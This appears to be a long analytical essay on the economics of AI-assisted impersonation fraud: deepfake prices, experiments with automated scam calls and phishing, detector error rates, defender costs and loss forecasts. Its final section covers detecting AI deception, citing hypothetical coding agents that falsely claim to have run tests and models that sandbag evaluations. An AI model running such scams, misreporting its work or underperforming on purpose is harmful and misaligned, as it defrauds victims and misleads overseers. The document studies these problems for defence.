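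In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a call in Joe Biden's voice telling them not to vote in the state's primary. The man who made the recording said it took less than 20 minutes and cost $1, according to NBC News' *A magician says a Democratic operative paid him* (2024). Payment records show that he received $150, a figure also given in *Statement of Commissioner Geoffrey Starks* (Starks, 2024), by a member of the US telecoms regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC).

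Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls, said the whole operation cost $500, according to Engadget's *FCC fines political consultant $6 million for deepfake robocalls*. The law firm Cooley (2024) says the campaign made more than 9,500 calls, so each cost about 5 cents. Kramer said he wanted to draw attention to the danger, which gave him a reason to give a low figure. If his figure is roughly right, the $150 fee for making the recording was 30% of the cost and the $1 spent on generating the voice was 0.2%, so free software would have saved almost nothing.

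The prices criminals charge are harder to interpret. The security company Kaspersky (2023) found deepfake videos on offer for $300 to $20,000 per minute. Kaspersky (2025) found real-time fakes advertised from $50 for video and $30 for voice messages. The lowest video price therefore fell sixfold, though the new prices may not be per minute. Kaspersky's announcement that deepfake services had become 400 times cheaper compares the highest price in the earlier report with the lowest video price in the later one. Kaspersky also thinks many of the advertisements are scams aimed at the buyers.

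Reports from 2026 add little. The Thai news site bangkokbiznews (2026), reporting a Kaspersky warning, gives a starting price of 1,000 baht (about $30), the same as the year before. The Russian article *Дипфейки для обмана пользователей мошенниками стали массовыми* (CNews, 2026) reports that deepfakes have become 100 times cheaper. That claim appears to come from a vendor, Smart Engines, and deserves the same caution as the figure of 400.

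### The price of an automated call

In *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams*, Fang, Bowman and Kang (2024) tested whether an AI system could carry out a scam by phone without human help. They tried five kinds of scam five times each, and nine of the 25 attempts succeeded. A successful scam cost less than $0.75 on average, ranging from $0.12 for a cryptocurrency transfer to $2.51 for a bank transfer.

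These figures leave out the failures. If a failed attempt cost as much as a successful one of the same kind, all 25 attempts would have cost about $16.35, or $1.82 per success, and each successful bank transfer would have cost $12.55. A more serious limitation is that a researcher played a gullible, cooperative victim. The experiment therefore shows that software could complete the steps of a scam, but not that it could persuade anyone, and the figure of under $0.75 covers only computing.

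*On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (2024) tested whether an AI caller could persuade people to reveal confidential information, a form of phone phishing called "vishing". The 240 paid participants each played the secretary of an invented company. Among those not warned about such calls, 77% gave the information, compared with 33% of those given the strongest warning. Each attempt cost about 39 cents, so each success cost between $0.50 and $1.16, depending on the warning.

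The participants had nothing of their own to lose, so real employees might be more careful. The AI also obtained information, which a fraudster would still have to turn into money. But the warnings are encouraging, since they were cheap and more than doubled the attacker's cost per success. Of the 116 participants who gave nothing away, 48 had put the caller off, for example by suggesting that the caller try a colleague or email the company.

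Both experiments used 2024 models, and newer ones would probably fail less often. For written messages, *Spear Phishing With Large Language Models* (2023) put the cost of a deceptive email tailored to one person at less than a cent with one model and a few cents with a better one. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) puts it at 0.2 to 0.4 cents.

### Does the falling price of AI apply to fraud?

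Roodman and Bye, writing for the research group Epoch AI, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year (*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, 2026). At that rate, a call that cost 39 cents in 2024 would have cost about a quarter of a cent in 2026.

Scam calls may not have become cheaper so quickly. The five benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games of skill (Roodman 2026, *The plunging price of thought*), and none measures speech or persuasion. Other estimates vary widely by task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites yearly price declines ranging from about threefold on one mathematics test to 1,000-fold at some levels of performance.

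Roodman and Bye find that the cost of achieving a given score falls 75-fold a year when AI first reaches it, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. Models could already hold a scam conversation in 2024, so the slower rate is probably the better estimate for that part of an attack.

The language model also made up only a small part of the cost. Using costs from the vishing experiment, the table shows how a 13-fold fall in price would change the total, first for the language model alone and then for both the language model and speech synthesis.

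| Cost per call | 2024 | Cheaper language model | Cheaper speech too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech synthesis | 27.7¢ | 27.7¢ | 2.1¢ |
| Language model | 6.5¢ | 0.5¢ | 0.5¢ |
| Telephone line | 3.2¢ | 3.2¢ | 3.2¢ |
| Speech recognition | 1.1¢ | 1.1¢ | 1.1¢ |
| Total | 38.5¢ | 32.5¢ | 6.9¢ |

If the language model alone became 13 times cheaper, a call would cost only 16% less, because speech synthesis made up 72% of the cost at the provider's commercial rate of about 20 cents per 1,000 characters. If speech synthesis also became 13 times cheaper, the telephone line would be the largest cost.

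### The break-even condition

An attempt at impersonation pays, on average, when

(1 − d) × s × L > c

Here d is the chance that a defence stops the attempt, s is the chance that an unstopped attempt succeeds, L is the sum taken and c is the cost of the attempt.

Suppose defences stop 90% of a fraudster's attempts, 5% of the rest succeed, and each success brings in $2,000. Each attempt then brings in 0.10 × 0.05 × $2,000 = $10 on average. The table shows what happens if the cost of an attempt falls from $5 to 50 cents.

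| | Cost of an attempt | Share not stopped | Average takings | Return per $1 spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | $5.00 | 10% | $10 | $2 |
| Cheaper attempts | $0.50 | 10% | $10 | $20 |
| Cheaper attempts, better defence | $0.50 | 1% | $1 | $2 |

When the cost of an attempt falls tenfold, the share of attempts that get through must also fall tenfold to keep the fraudster's return and the number of thefts per dollar the same. With $5,000, the fraudster could at first make 1,000 attempts and expect five thefts. The same money later pays for 10,000 attempts and 50 thefts, unless the better defence brings the number back to five. Even then the fraud remains profitable, and the defence would have to let through fewer than 0.5% of attempts to make it unprofitable.

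An operator can cut the share of fake calls a detector passes from 10% to 1% by moving its threshold, but the detector will then flag many more genuine calls. If a detector has an equal error rate (EER) of 5%, and its scores for genuine and fake calls follow bell curves of the same width, a threshold that passes 10% of fakes flags about 2% of genuine calls, while one that passes 1% of fakes flags about 17%. To pass only 1% of fakes and still flag about 2% of genuine calls, the detector would need an EER of about 1.5%.

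A second safeguard may be easier to add than a better detector. If a detector stops 90% of fakes and a callback stops 90% of the rest, only 1% get past both.

The cost of an attempt matters much less for large thefts. The average reported loss from business email compromise in 2025 was $123,000, so attempts costing $1,000 each would be profitable if more than 1 in 123 succeeded. Saving a few hundred dollars on a fake video would rarely change a fraudster's decision. Cheaper fakes should matter most for small thefts from many people.

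Fake broadcasts are an exception, because one video can reach many victims. Kaspersky (2023) describes streams in which a fake celebrity promises to double any cryptocurrency that viewers send, and estimates that a victim can lose between $1,000 and $460,000. Even at the old top price of $20,000 for a minute of video, 20 victims losing $1,000 each would have covered the cost. Deepfakes may have been affordable for this kind of fraud well before prices fell.

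### A worked case from email

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) gives the most complete numbers, although it covers email, not fake voices or faces. The researchers sent deceptive emails to 101 volunteers. About 54% of those who received an email written entirely by AI clicked its link, the same rate as for emails written by human experts.

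To estimate profit, the researchers assumed that 2.35% of clicks lead to a payment, the median rate for ordinary online marketing, and that a payment is worth $136, an industry estimate. The average takings per email are then

0.538 × 0.0235 × $136 = $1.72

The AI and the sending cost 5 cents per email. An assumed minute of human work adds 9 cents at the average Russian wage. The total of 14 cents is far below $1.72, so the attack is profitable if nothing stops it.

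In the same experiment, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, flagged 97.25% of 363 phishing and spam emails. If a filter stopped that share of the attacker's emails, the average takings would fall to 4.7 cents and the attack would lose money. But if the cost then fell tenfold, to 1.4 cents, the attack would be profitable again unless the filter stopped more than 99.2% of emails.

The filter may also be less practical than it looks. It flagged none of the 18 legitimate emails, but with so small a sample, its actual false alarm rate could be as high as 15%. The $136 and 2.35% figures are even less reliable, since neither comes from the experiment. With the lowest marketing rate, 0.6%, and American wages, the attacker would lose about $11 an hour even without a filter.

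### When one alarm stops the rest

The tenfold rule assumes that attempts are independent, so that a failure costs the fraudster only the price of that attempt. Many attacks on a single organisation are not like this. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) models an attacker who sends several deceptive messages to one organisation, where a single report exposes them all. If p is the chance that a recipient clicks and a the chance that a message raises an alarm, the chance of getting in unnoticed with n messages is

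(1 − (1 − p)^n) × (1 − a)^n

Sending more messages raises the chance of a click but also the chance of an alarm. If AI-written messages persuade 30% of recipients and very few raise an alarm, the attacker does best by sending nine and gets in unnoticed about 84% of the time. If an automated detector catches just 25% of messages, the best number falls to two and the chance of success to 28%.

A mediocre detector can therefore be valuable when people share its warnings, and cheap messages don't help an attacker who can't risk sending many. A fraudster who phones unrelated strangers doesn't face this limit unless victims' reports reach the next target's bank in time.

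### Costs that fall more slowly

As the price of the fake has fallen, so has the cost of researching a target and writing the message. In the email experiment, this work took a person about 34 minutes, while AI did it for about 4 cents and found accurate, useful information for 88% of targets. But those targets were university volunteers, many of whom probably had public profiles. Learning who can approve a company's payments, or which deal it is about to close, is likely to be harder.

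Human labour makes up a larger share of an attack's cost as computing gets cheaper. At the average American wage, the one minute of human work per email would cost 58 cents, more than ten times the cost of the AI. Building the system also took an estimated 260 hours, worth about $16,120. An attacker paying Russian wages would need about 10,000 targets to recover that under the middle assumption and 54,000 under the least favourable one.

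The fraudster must also receive the money and move it before a bank freezes it. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *Web fraud enters a new age* that complete synthetic identities, which can pass identity checks, sell for as little as $200. These identities don't impersonate a particular real person, but their price roughly indicates what criminals pay for things other than a voice.

The fraudster pays some of these costs only after a success. If m is the cost of collecting the money from one successful theft, the condition becomes

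(1 − d) × s × (L − m) > c

When m is $200, a $2,000 theft leaves the criminal $1,800. A $136 theft loses money however cheap the message is, unless the criminal can spread the $200 over several thefts. Freezing accounts quickly makes it harder to spread the cost. Recovering stolen money lowers L directly. If banks recovered 58% of every theft, as the FBI's team did for the cases it handled in 2025, that would offset a 2.4-fold fall in the cost of an attempt.

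Punishment is also a cost. The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) imposed a $6 million penalty on Kramer, 12,000 times what he said he had spent. Even a small chance of such a fine should deter a fraudster. But Kramer was an American whose payment to the man who made the recording could be traced, and criminals abroad may see little risk of being punished.

Defenders can also try to waste a fraudster's time. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) models AI decoys that pose as victims to gather intelligence on scammers, who then have to work out which of their targets are real. If nine in ten apparently willing victims were decoys, s would fall tenfold. But scammers can use AI to screen out decoys, so defenders would have to keep improving them.

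### What the defender pays

A fraudster pays for each attempt, while a bank that screens its calls pays to check every call, even though nearly all are genuine. The bank also pays staff to deal with false alarms and developers to keep the detector up to date. Public figures for these costs are scarce, so the following example uses invented prices.

Suppose a bank receives a million calls a year. Screening costs 1 cent per call, each false alarm costs $5 in staff time, and retraining costs $20,000 a year. The table compares two detectors, one with the false rejection rate that the best commercial product achieved on ASVspoof 5 and the other with the contest winner's rate.

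| Yearly cost | 0.16% of genuine calls flagged | 2.59% of genuine calls flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| False alarms | $8,000 | $129,500 |
| Retraining | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Total | $38,000 | $159,500 |

If 5% of unstopped fakes succeed and each success costs the bank $2,000, as in the earlier example, each fake the bank stops saves it $100 on average. The better detector pays for itself only if the bank receives at least about 380 fakes a year, and the other needs about 1,640. A bank that receives 100 would spend more on either detector than it could save, even though the fraud may be profitable for the criminal. The calculation leaves out genuine customers who give up after a false alarm and any fraudsters the detector deters.

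The bank could instead screen only the riskiest calls. If 10,000 of the million calls ask for a large transfer, screening those with the better detector costs about $100, and false alarms cost about $80. Almost all the remaining expense is retraining. Calling back all 10,000 customers at $5 each would cost $50,000, which is more than using the detector, but the bank would have no detector to retrain when a new voice generator appeared.

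Another option is to judge what a caller is trying to do instead of how the voice sounds. *Vishing-Tactics-Bench* (Lee, Sul and colleagues, 2026) tests programs that predict during a call whether it will lead to harm, with a strict limit on false alarms. A new voice generator alone would not make such a program outdated, but new scam tactics might. The 5,645 test calls were synthetic, so the results may not carry over to real customers.

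Some of the cost falls on telephone companies. In the Biden case, the carrier Lingo Telecom gave the calls the highest level of assurance that their caller ID was genuine, though it was false. According to Telecompetitor, Lingo paid a $1 million penalty and agreed to verify each customer's identity and line of business. It can now give that level of assurance only to numbers it has supplied to the caller. These checks cost money even when the customer is honest.

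## How has the balance moved, and could anyone have forecast it?

Public records of synthetic speech quality begin in 2005, with the first Blizzard Challenge. Contests to detect synthetic speech began in 2015, and 2025 is the only year for which the FBI has labelled AI-related fraud. These records can't show whether detection kept pace between 2005 and 2015, or whether AI-related fraud is growing.

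| Measure | Years covered | Direction | Rough size of change | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector error on speech | 2015–2026 | Down on any fixed test, no clear trend from one test to the next | Almost ninefold fall on the 2021 deepfake recordings | High for fixed tests, low for future fakes |
| Fraud losses | AI label: 2025 only. British impersonation losses: 2020–2025 | Unknown for AI, down in Britain | British losses halved after 2021 | High for the British total, very low for AI's part in it |
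| Attack cost | 2019–2025 | Down | Sixfold to more than a hundredfold, depending on the item | High for direction, low for size |

The ninefold fall in error rate comes from a detector that Wang and colleagues trained on three ASVspoof collections. Its equal error rate (EER) on the 2021 deepfake recordings was 1.80%, compared with 15.64% for the contest winner. Researchers had studied those recordings for years by then, so the fall shows what detectors can learn about a known set of fakes.

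The figures for attack cost are the least consistent. A journalist needed two weeks to make a face-swap video in 2019, and another report gave eight minutes in 2023. The World Economic Forum (2025) put the time for a convincing fake video at 45 minutes with free software. The three sources probably had different standards for an acceptable fake, since the tools had not become slower.

### Four estimates

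The balance has moved towards the defender for fake speech that resembles a detector's training data. The best detectors now make few errors on these fakes, including those from systems that can clone a voice from a short sample. We are fairly confident of this, although the same detectors do worse when someone replays or compresses the recording.

For unseen generators, the evidence is weaker and differs between speech and video. The best speech detectors of 2026 have much lower error rates across many collections than those of 2021, so the balance has probably moved towards defenders who keep their detectors up to date. A defender who installed a detector in 2021 and never updated it is worse off than before. Video detectors trained on old face swaps did little better than guessing on the newest clips, and there is too little evidence on retrained ones to tell which way the balance has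 moved.

The balance has moved towards attackers when the target is a person with no detector and no rule about confirming payments. Listeners catch about as many fakes as they did in 2021, but impersonators now need seconds of the voice they are copying instead of hours, and they can buy a clone from a commercial service. Confidence in this conclusion is moderate because listeners in the experiments can't question the speaker as a suspicious person would.

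Each attempt has also become cheaper for the attacker, but how much cheaper depends on how much human work the attack still needs.

A simple calculation combines these estimates. If the sum taken and the victim's willingness to pay stay the same, then

change in thefts per dollar = fall in cost × (share of fakes passed now / share passed before)

The table applies this to three kinds of target and three assumptions about cost. A value of 1 means a fraudster can commit as many thefts per dollar as before.

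| Target | Cost halves | Cost falls tenfold | Cost falls a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector retrained on similar fakes | 0.2 | 1.2 | 12 |
| Detector with the same error rate as before | 2 | 10 | 100 |
| Listener without a detector | 2.1 | 11 | 106 |

The first row uses the fall in EER, from 15.64% to 1.80%, as a stand-in for the fall in the share of fakes that the detector passed. The last row uses the share of fakes that listeners missed in Müller and Choong's experiments, 27.1% in 2021 and 28.8% in 2026. Retraining roughly cancels the attacker's gain from a tenfold fall in cost, but a hundredfold fall leaves the attacker far ahead even against the retrained detector.

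A hundredfold fall is plausible for the price of the fake but not for the cost of a whole attack, so the first two columns are more realistic for most frauds. For very large thefts, the share of attempts that get through is a better measure than thefts per dollar.

Averaging the middle column into a single index of about 7 would hide a large difference between targets. A bank with a retrained detector is roughly where it started, while a person answering the phone is much worse off. The average also depends on how many attacks each target receives, and fraudsters choose their targets. If they moved from banks to private individuals because bank detectors had improved, an index with fixed weights would not reflect the change.

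These ratios do not predict losses either, because the calculation holds payment controls constant. British impersonation losses halved while fakes became cheaper.

### If AI replaced frauds that would have happened anyway

The estimate for fraud depends heavily on what criminals would have done without AI. IC3, the FBI's complaint centre, recorded $893 million in AI-labelled losses for 2025. The table reuses the invented inputs from the earlier formula for extra losses and adds the case where AI only replaced other methods. The last column compares the result with the $10.6 billion growth in all reported losses since 2022.

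| Assumption | Extra losses in 2025 | Largest possible share of growth since 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| AI only replaced other methods | $0 | 0% |
| 60% of labelled losses really involved AI, 30% of those were extra, and the label caught every case | $161 million | 1.5% |
| The same, but the label caught one-fifth of AI-assisted losses | $804 million | 8% |
| 90% really involved AI, 80% of those were extra, and the label caught one-fifth | $3.2 billion | 30% |

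The shares are upper limits because they assume that AI caused no extra losses in 2022. Even in the most extreme case, other causes account for 70% of the growth.

The ages of victims provide a little evidence for replacement. According to the FBI, people aged 60 or over suffered 39% of AI-labelled losses and 37% of all reported losses. If AI had opened up a new kind of fraud, the ages of its victims might have differed more from those of other scams. But many other explanations fit. Older people also filed only 14% of AI-labelled complaints, compared with 20% of all complaints, which may mean that they recognise AI less often.

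Under full replacement, the balance would still have moved towards attackers in one respect, because a scammer who uses a chatbot instead of paying someone to write messages keeps more of the money, even though victims lose no more than before. Losses labelled as AI-related would then be a badly misleading measure of harm, since they could rise from $893 million towards the full $20.9 billion as criminals switched to AI, without any additional theft.

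### A forecast made in 2019

The contest results available in 2019 seemed to support an optimistic forecast. The lowest EER for synthetic and converted speech had fallen from about 1.2% in 2015 to 0.22% in 2019, about 35% a year. The table extends that trend.

| Contest task | Forecast from the trend | Lowest EER |
|---|---|---|
| 2021, telephone | 0.09% | 1.32% |
| 2021, deepfake | 0.09% | 15.64% |
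| ASVspoof 5 (2024), closed | 0.03% | 8.61% |
| ASVspoof 5 (2024), open | 0.03% | 2.59% |

The forecast for the 2021 deepfake task would have been too low by a factor of more than 160. Two results from contests that are hard to compare were a poor basis for a trend.

A more careful forecaster could have used the rest of the 2019 results. Todisco and colleagues listed the scores of all 48 teams that attempted the synthetic speech task. The median EER was 7.8%, about 35 times the winner's. An organisation that expected to have an ordinary detector and face new fakes that were no easier to detect would have forecast an error of about 8% or more. The lowest error on the 2021 deepfake task was still twice 8%, but this forecast would have led to much better decisions than one of 0.09%.

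The 2021 rules were another warning, because contestants had to train on 2019 data but were tested on new kinds of fakes and recordings. The summary of Yamagishi and colleagues' report nevertheless describes the deepfake results as close to those of earlier contests, which is hard to reconcile with error rates of 15.64% and 0.22%.

### What forward tests would have predicted

Forward tests, in which the fakes are newer than the detector's training data, would have given a more realistic forecast. Wang and colleagues varied one detector's training data, and some of their results amount to forward tests.

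| Training data | Test data | EER |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 2019, synthetic speech | 11.74% |
| 2019 | 2021, deepfake | 4.58% |
| 2019 | ASVspoof 5 | 10.86% |
| 2015 and 2019 | ASVspoof 5 | 13.51% |

A forecaster who had seen the first row would have expected an error of roughly 12% on the next set of fakes. The errors in the other rows range from 5% to 14%, and the best entry on the 2021 deepfake task had an error of 15.64%. The forward test gives the right order of magnitude each time, but it doesn't predict which new collection will be the hardest.

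This is partly a reconstruction, because the design uses the foundation model wav2vec 2.0, which did not exist in 2019. A detector from that time would probably have done worse. But the comparison also shows that contest scores can be misleading. After training on the 2019 data, this detector had an EER of 6.35% on the 2019 test, about 29 times the winner's, so someone choosing between designs by their 2019 scores would have rejected it. Yet its EER on the 2021 deepfake recordings was 4.58%, far lower than any contestant's.

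*Performance Decay in Deepfake Detection* (Richings, Leblanc and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test on video over a much shorter period, using DeepSpeak, a collection of genuine and fake videos of people talking to webcams. DeepSpeak's first version appeared in August 2024, and its creators generated the second in April 2025 with different software and people. The researchers trained a detector on each version and tested both detectors on both versions.

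| Training data | Test data | AUC | Fakes caught | Genuine videos flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older version | Older version | 0.997 | 98.7% | 2.7% |
| Older version | Newer version | 0.902 | 64.2% | 4.2% |
| Newer version | Newer version | 0.998 | 99.2% | 0.3% |
| Newer version | Older version | 0.945 | 97.8% | 24.2% |

A buyer who relied on the first row would have expected the detector to miss about 1 fake in 77. On videos made some months later, it missed more than 1 in 3. Retraining on the newer version fixed this completely, so the newer fakes were no harder to detect for a detector trained on them.

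Richings and colleagues attribute the larger drop in the forward direction to the higher quality and greater variety of the newer fakes. Just over half of the newer fakes were talking figures made from a single photograph, a type missing from the older version. But better generators can't explain the last row, where a detector trained on newer material flagged almost a quarter of the older genuine videos as fake. Some of the loss in both directions must come from differences between the collections, such as the people and their cameras.

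The same experiment tests the formula from Fontana and colleagues, under which a detector's AUC on the next collection of fakes should not exceed 0.594. The detector in the second row scored 0.902, so the formula did not hold for a detector trained and tested on similar webcam videos.

The age of a detector's training data is not a reliable basis for a forecast either. *Deepfake Detection that Generalizes Across Benchmarks* (2025) compares three versions of a face detector, trained on collections from 2019 (FaceForensics++), 2021 and 2025 (the newer version of DeepSpeak). On test collections released between 2019 and 2025, the version trained on FaceForensics++ often did as well as the others or better. The paper attributes this to the variety of fakes in that collection.

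Nine detectors trained on FaceForensics++ had AUCs of only 0.44 to 0.70 on the 2026 clips in *DF26*, in which a generator had created the whole scene. FaceForensics++ apparently remained useful for training while new fakes were still altered or animated faces, but lost most of its value when fully generated scenes appeared. A forecaster would need to predict when new kinds of generator will arrive, which no benchmark measures.

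### Forecasts of fraud losses

The most widely quoted forecast comes from Deloitte, a consulting firm. In 2024 its Center for Financial Services predicted that generative AI could enable US fraud losses to reach $40 billion by 2027, up from $12.3 billion in 2023. Its analysts scored each of the 26 crime types in the FBI's data for exposure to generative AI, then assumed growth rates for conservative, base and aggressive adoption.

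Deloitte's $12.3 billion cannot be AI-related fraud alone, because total losses reported to the FBI in 2023 were $12.5 billion. The forecast in effect covers almost all reported internet crime, so comparing its $40 billion with the $893 million in AI-labelled losses does not show that it was too high by a factor of 45.

The forecast has been close to total losses so far. Growing from $12.3 billion to $40 billion in four years takes about 34% a year, which would have put losses at $22.2 billion in 2025. Deloitte gives the growth rate as 32%, which would lead to $21.4 billion in 2025 and only $37 billion in 2027. Actual losses in 2025 were $20.9 billion, slightly below both projections for that year.

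This success is weak evidence that AI raised losses. Reported losses grew by an average of about 36% a year from 2015 to 2023, before generative AI could have had much effect. Extending that growth, without considering AI, would have given $23 billion for 2025 and $42 billion for 2027. Deloitte's figure is close to what the old trend alone implied.

The part of the forecast most relevant to impersonation has done much worse. Deloitte estimated that email fraud using generative AI could reach about $11.5 billion by 2027 if criminals adopted the technology aggressively. Reported losses from business email compromise, with or without AI, were $3.05 billion in 2025 and would have to almost double in each of the next two years to reach that figure. Deloitte presented this as a high scenario, so a lower outcome would not refute its method, but there is no sign in the record so far that losses will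 grow that fast.

Total losses stayed near the forecast even though email fraud barely grew, because other crimes, especially investment fraud paid in cryptocurrency, grew faster. The close match in the total therefore doesn't show that the forecast's reasoning was right.

A second forecast from Deloitte covers payments that criminals trick people into making. In its baseline case, US losses rise from an estimated $8.3 billion in 2024 to $14.9 billion in 2028, or about 16% a year. This is half the growth rate of the first forecast, although the two cover many of the same scams. The second forecast uses 20 categories from the Federal Trade Commission's data, so checking its accuracy will require applying the same categories and adjustments to the 2028 data.

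The security company CYFIRMA made a much less careful forecast in its *Crystal Ball Series*. In January 2026 it predicted annual deepfake fraud losses of $5 billion to $10 billion or more from 2026 onwards. In a mid-year update it judged the forecast to be on track, citing losses of $1 billion in 2025, before the forecast period began. Losses would have to rise at least fivefold in a year to meet the prediction.

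CYFIRMA's own numbers also conflict. It describes the $1 billion as a 669% rise in a year, which would mean about $130 million in 2024, but elsewhere it gives $130 million as a five-year total. No official series counts deepfake fraud worldwide, so no one can check the company's claim that its forecast was correct.

Other forecasts are too vague to score. Fortune (2025) published a prediction in December that deepfakes would move towards real-time video in 2026 and evade detection systems more easily. Live face and voice conversion already existed, and the prediction isn't specific about which detectors should fail or by how much.

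### Forecasting sites

Forecasting sites avoid some of this vagueness by fixing a question and a deadline in advance. Metaculus, where volunteers estimate the probabilities of future events, has settled at least three questions about deepfakes. One was whether a deepfake of a candidate in the 2018 US elections would get two million views. In December 2022, the site asked whether a deepfake that caused real damage would make the front page of a major news source in 2023. In May 2023, it asked whether a politician in a G20 country would blame a deepfake for losing a major election before 2025.

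Metaculus scores a yes-or-no forecast as

100 × (1 + log₂ p)

where p is the probability given to what actually happened. A forecast of 50% scores 0, certainty in the right answer scores 100, and confident mistakes score far below 0. The site averages the score over the time a question is open. The table compares that average with the score for the community's last forecast alone.

| Question | Last forecast | Outcome | Score of last forecast | Average score while open |
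|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two million views, 2018 | 20% | No | 68 | 63 |
| Front page, 2023 | 75% | Yes | 58 | 31 |
| Election defeat, before 2025 | 1% | No | 99 | −52 |

The volunteers' last forecasts did very well, with an average score of 75, but their average over the whole period was 14, only a little better than answering 50% every time. The difference comes mainly from the third question, where their whole-period score of −52 was equivalent to giving a probability of about 65% to an event that did not happen. Their final forecast of 1% on that question was easy because the deadline had almost arrived.

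Three questions are far too few to judge how well people forecast deepfakes in general. All three also concern publicity or politics, so a forecaster could have answered them perfectly without knowing anything about detector error or bank fraud.

Manifold's *Fully indistinguishable fast human deepfakes before 2030*, a play-money market that is still open, is closer to the subject. In March 2026, its price implied a 68% probability of "yes". The market will resolve to "no" if its creator knows of a method that misses fewer than 15% of fakes and flags fewer than 15% of genuine clips. The fakes must last less than a minute, take no more than five minutes to generate and need no more than $1,000 of computing. Methods that ask the person on screen to do something do not count.

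In the experiment by Richings and colleagues, the detector easily met both limits on fakes like those in its training data, but an older version missed 36% of newer ones. "No" is therefore much more likely if developers may first collect examples from the new generator. The market's creator promises to allow a reasonable time to find or develop a method but doesn't say how long, so the 68% is partly a forecast of how the creator will apply the rules.

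### A longer contest over payment cards

Banks have fought card fraud for decades, and they measure it as a share of the money spent, which no one yet does for impersonation. According to the European Central Bank's card-fraud reports, the rate was 3.8 cents per €100 in 2012, 4.1 cents in 2016, 3.6 cents in 2019 and 2.8 cents in 2021. The amount stolen rose from about €1.33 billion in 2012 to about €1.53 billion in 2021, but spending grew faster.

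The rate suggests that defenders gained some ground, even though total losses rose. Most records of impersonation give only total losses. The FBI reports $283 million in losses to credit card and cheque fraud for 2025, and among people aged 60 or over these losses more than doubled in a year, from $34 million to $72 million. This increase doesn't show whether a typical payment became riskier, because the figures don't include how much those people spent or what share of victims complained.

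Neither side gained a clear advantage in card fraud. Europe's card fraud rate stayed within a narrow range for about a decade while criminals changed their methods. Chips made cards harder to copy, and fraud moved to purchases made online or by phone, which accounted for about 60% of the value stolen in 2012 and 84% in 2021. The fall in the rate after 2019 coincided with European rules that require a second proof of identity for many online payments. Like a callback, that proof doesn't depend on recognising a fake.

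A forecaster might therefore expect impersonation to settle into a similar pattern, with a fairly steady rate of loss while attackers repeatedly move from protected targets to unprotected ones. The British figures fit this so far, since impersonation losses fell while investment scams grew.

But card issuers have advantages that most targets of impersonation lack. An issuer sees every payment on its cards, usually learns within weeks which ones were fraudulent because customers dispute them, and can retrain its software on those cases. No company sees every phone call, and a person deceived by a cloned voice may never find out how. So the record on cards is probably an optimistic guide to what detection alone can achieve against impersonation.

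### Questions that later data could settle

A useful forecast question needs a number, a date and a source that will publish the answer whatever it is. The first two questions below use existing annual records, while the other two need someone to run a test.

| Question | Data that would settle it | Starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Will losses reported to IC3 for 2027 reach $40 billion? | The FBI's annual report for 2027 | $20.9 billion in 2025 |
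| Will British losses in the four impersonation categories be higher in 2026 than in 2025? | UK Finance's annual report on 2026 | £139.3 million in 2025, after four yearly falls |
| Will any speech detector released by the end of 2026 have an EER below 5% on the next main ASVspoof test, without retraining? | The organisers' recordings and labels | 2.59% for the best open entry in 2024, but 10% to 27% for four leading entries on most older collections |
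| By the end of 2027, will an AI caller obtain confidential information from unwarned participants for less than 10 cents per success? | A repeat of the 2024 phone experiment, with all bills published | About 50 cents in 2024 |

The answer to the first question would show whether Deloitte's forecast was right. For the forecast to come true, losses would have to grow by 38% a year in 2026 and 2027. Since 2020 they have grown that fast only in 2021 and 2022. If they kept growing at the 2025 rate of 26% a year, they would reach about $33 billion in 2027. Even if the forecast came true, that would not show that AI was responsible.

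The British question is harder to forecast, because the rise in cases that Lloyds reported during 2026 may not extend to other banks. UK Finance could also revise its categories, so the question should use the 2025 definitions.

For the third question to be a true forward test, the detectors must stay exactly as their developers released them. Researchers should save copies now and fix each detector's threshold in advance. They could then report the shares of fakes missed and genuine recordings flagged at that threshold, along with the EER. If the organisers hold no new contest by the end of 2028, the question should lapse.

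The fourth question concerns the measure with the weakest record. Researchers repeating the 2024 test would need to use the same script, warnings and kind of participants, and should include failed calls in the cost. If the success rate were still 77%, a cost below 10 cents per success would mean spending less than 8 cents per call, compared with 39 cents in 2024. Speech synthesis, the largest cost, would therefore have to become several times cheaper. The researchers should publish each cost separately, because cheaper speech synthesis would affect phone fraud much more than email fraud.

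## What does the record suggest about detecting deception by AI systems?

Developers also hope to detect when an AI system itself misleads its users or the people overseeing it. A coding agent might claim to have run a test that it never ran, or a model might deliberately do badly on an evaluation of dangerous abilities. Unlike a cloned voice, which is synthetic whatever it says, a deceptive answer can be word for word the same as an honest one. But researchers test deception detectors much as they test deepfake detectors, on collections of labelled examples, so some of the same problems may arise.

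*Aletheia's Quest* (2026), Cadenza Labs' website for a lie-detection contest, uses the usual narrow definition of a lie, a statement that the model believes to be false. "Belief" here means what the model consistently answers when it isn't under pressure to lie, which separates lies from honest mistakes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) focuses more on strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. A model can deceive by leaving something out, without lying, and it can state falsehoods in a story without deceiving anyone.

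### Reading answers and reading activations

One kind of deception detector uses the text a model writes. *How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) describes an early version. After a suspected lie, it asks the model a fixed set of unrelated questions, such as whether it is ever wrong to lie, and uses the answers to classify whether the model lied. It is now more common to have a second language model judge the conversation. The judge may also see the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write before they answer.

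The other kind reads the model's internal activity. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

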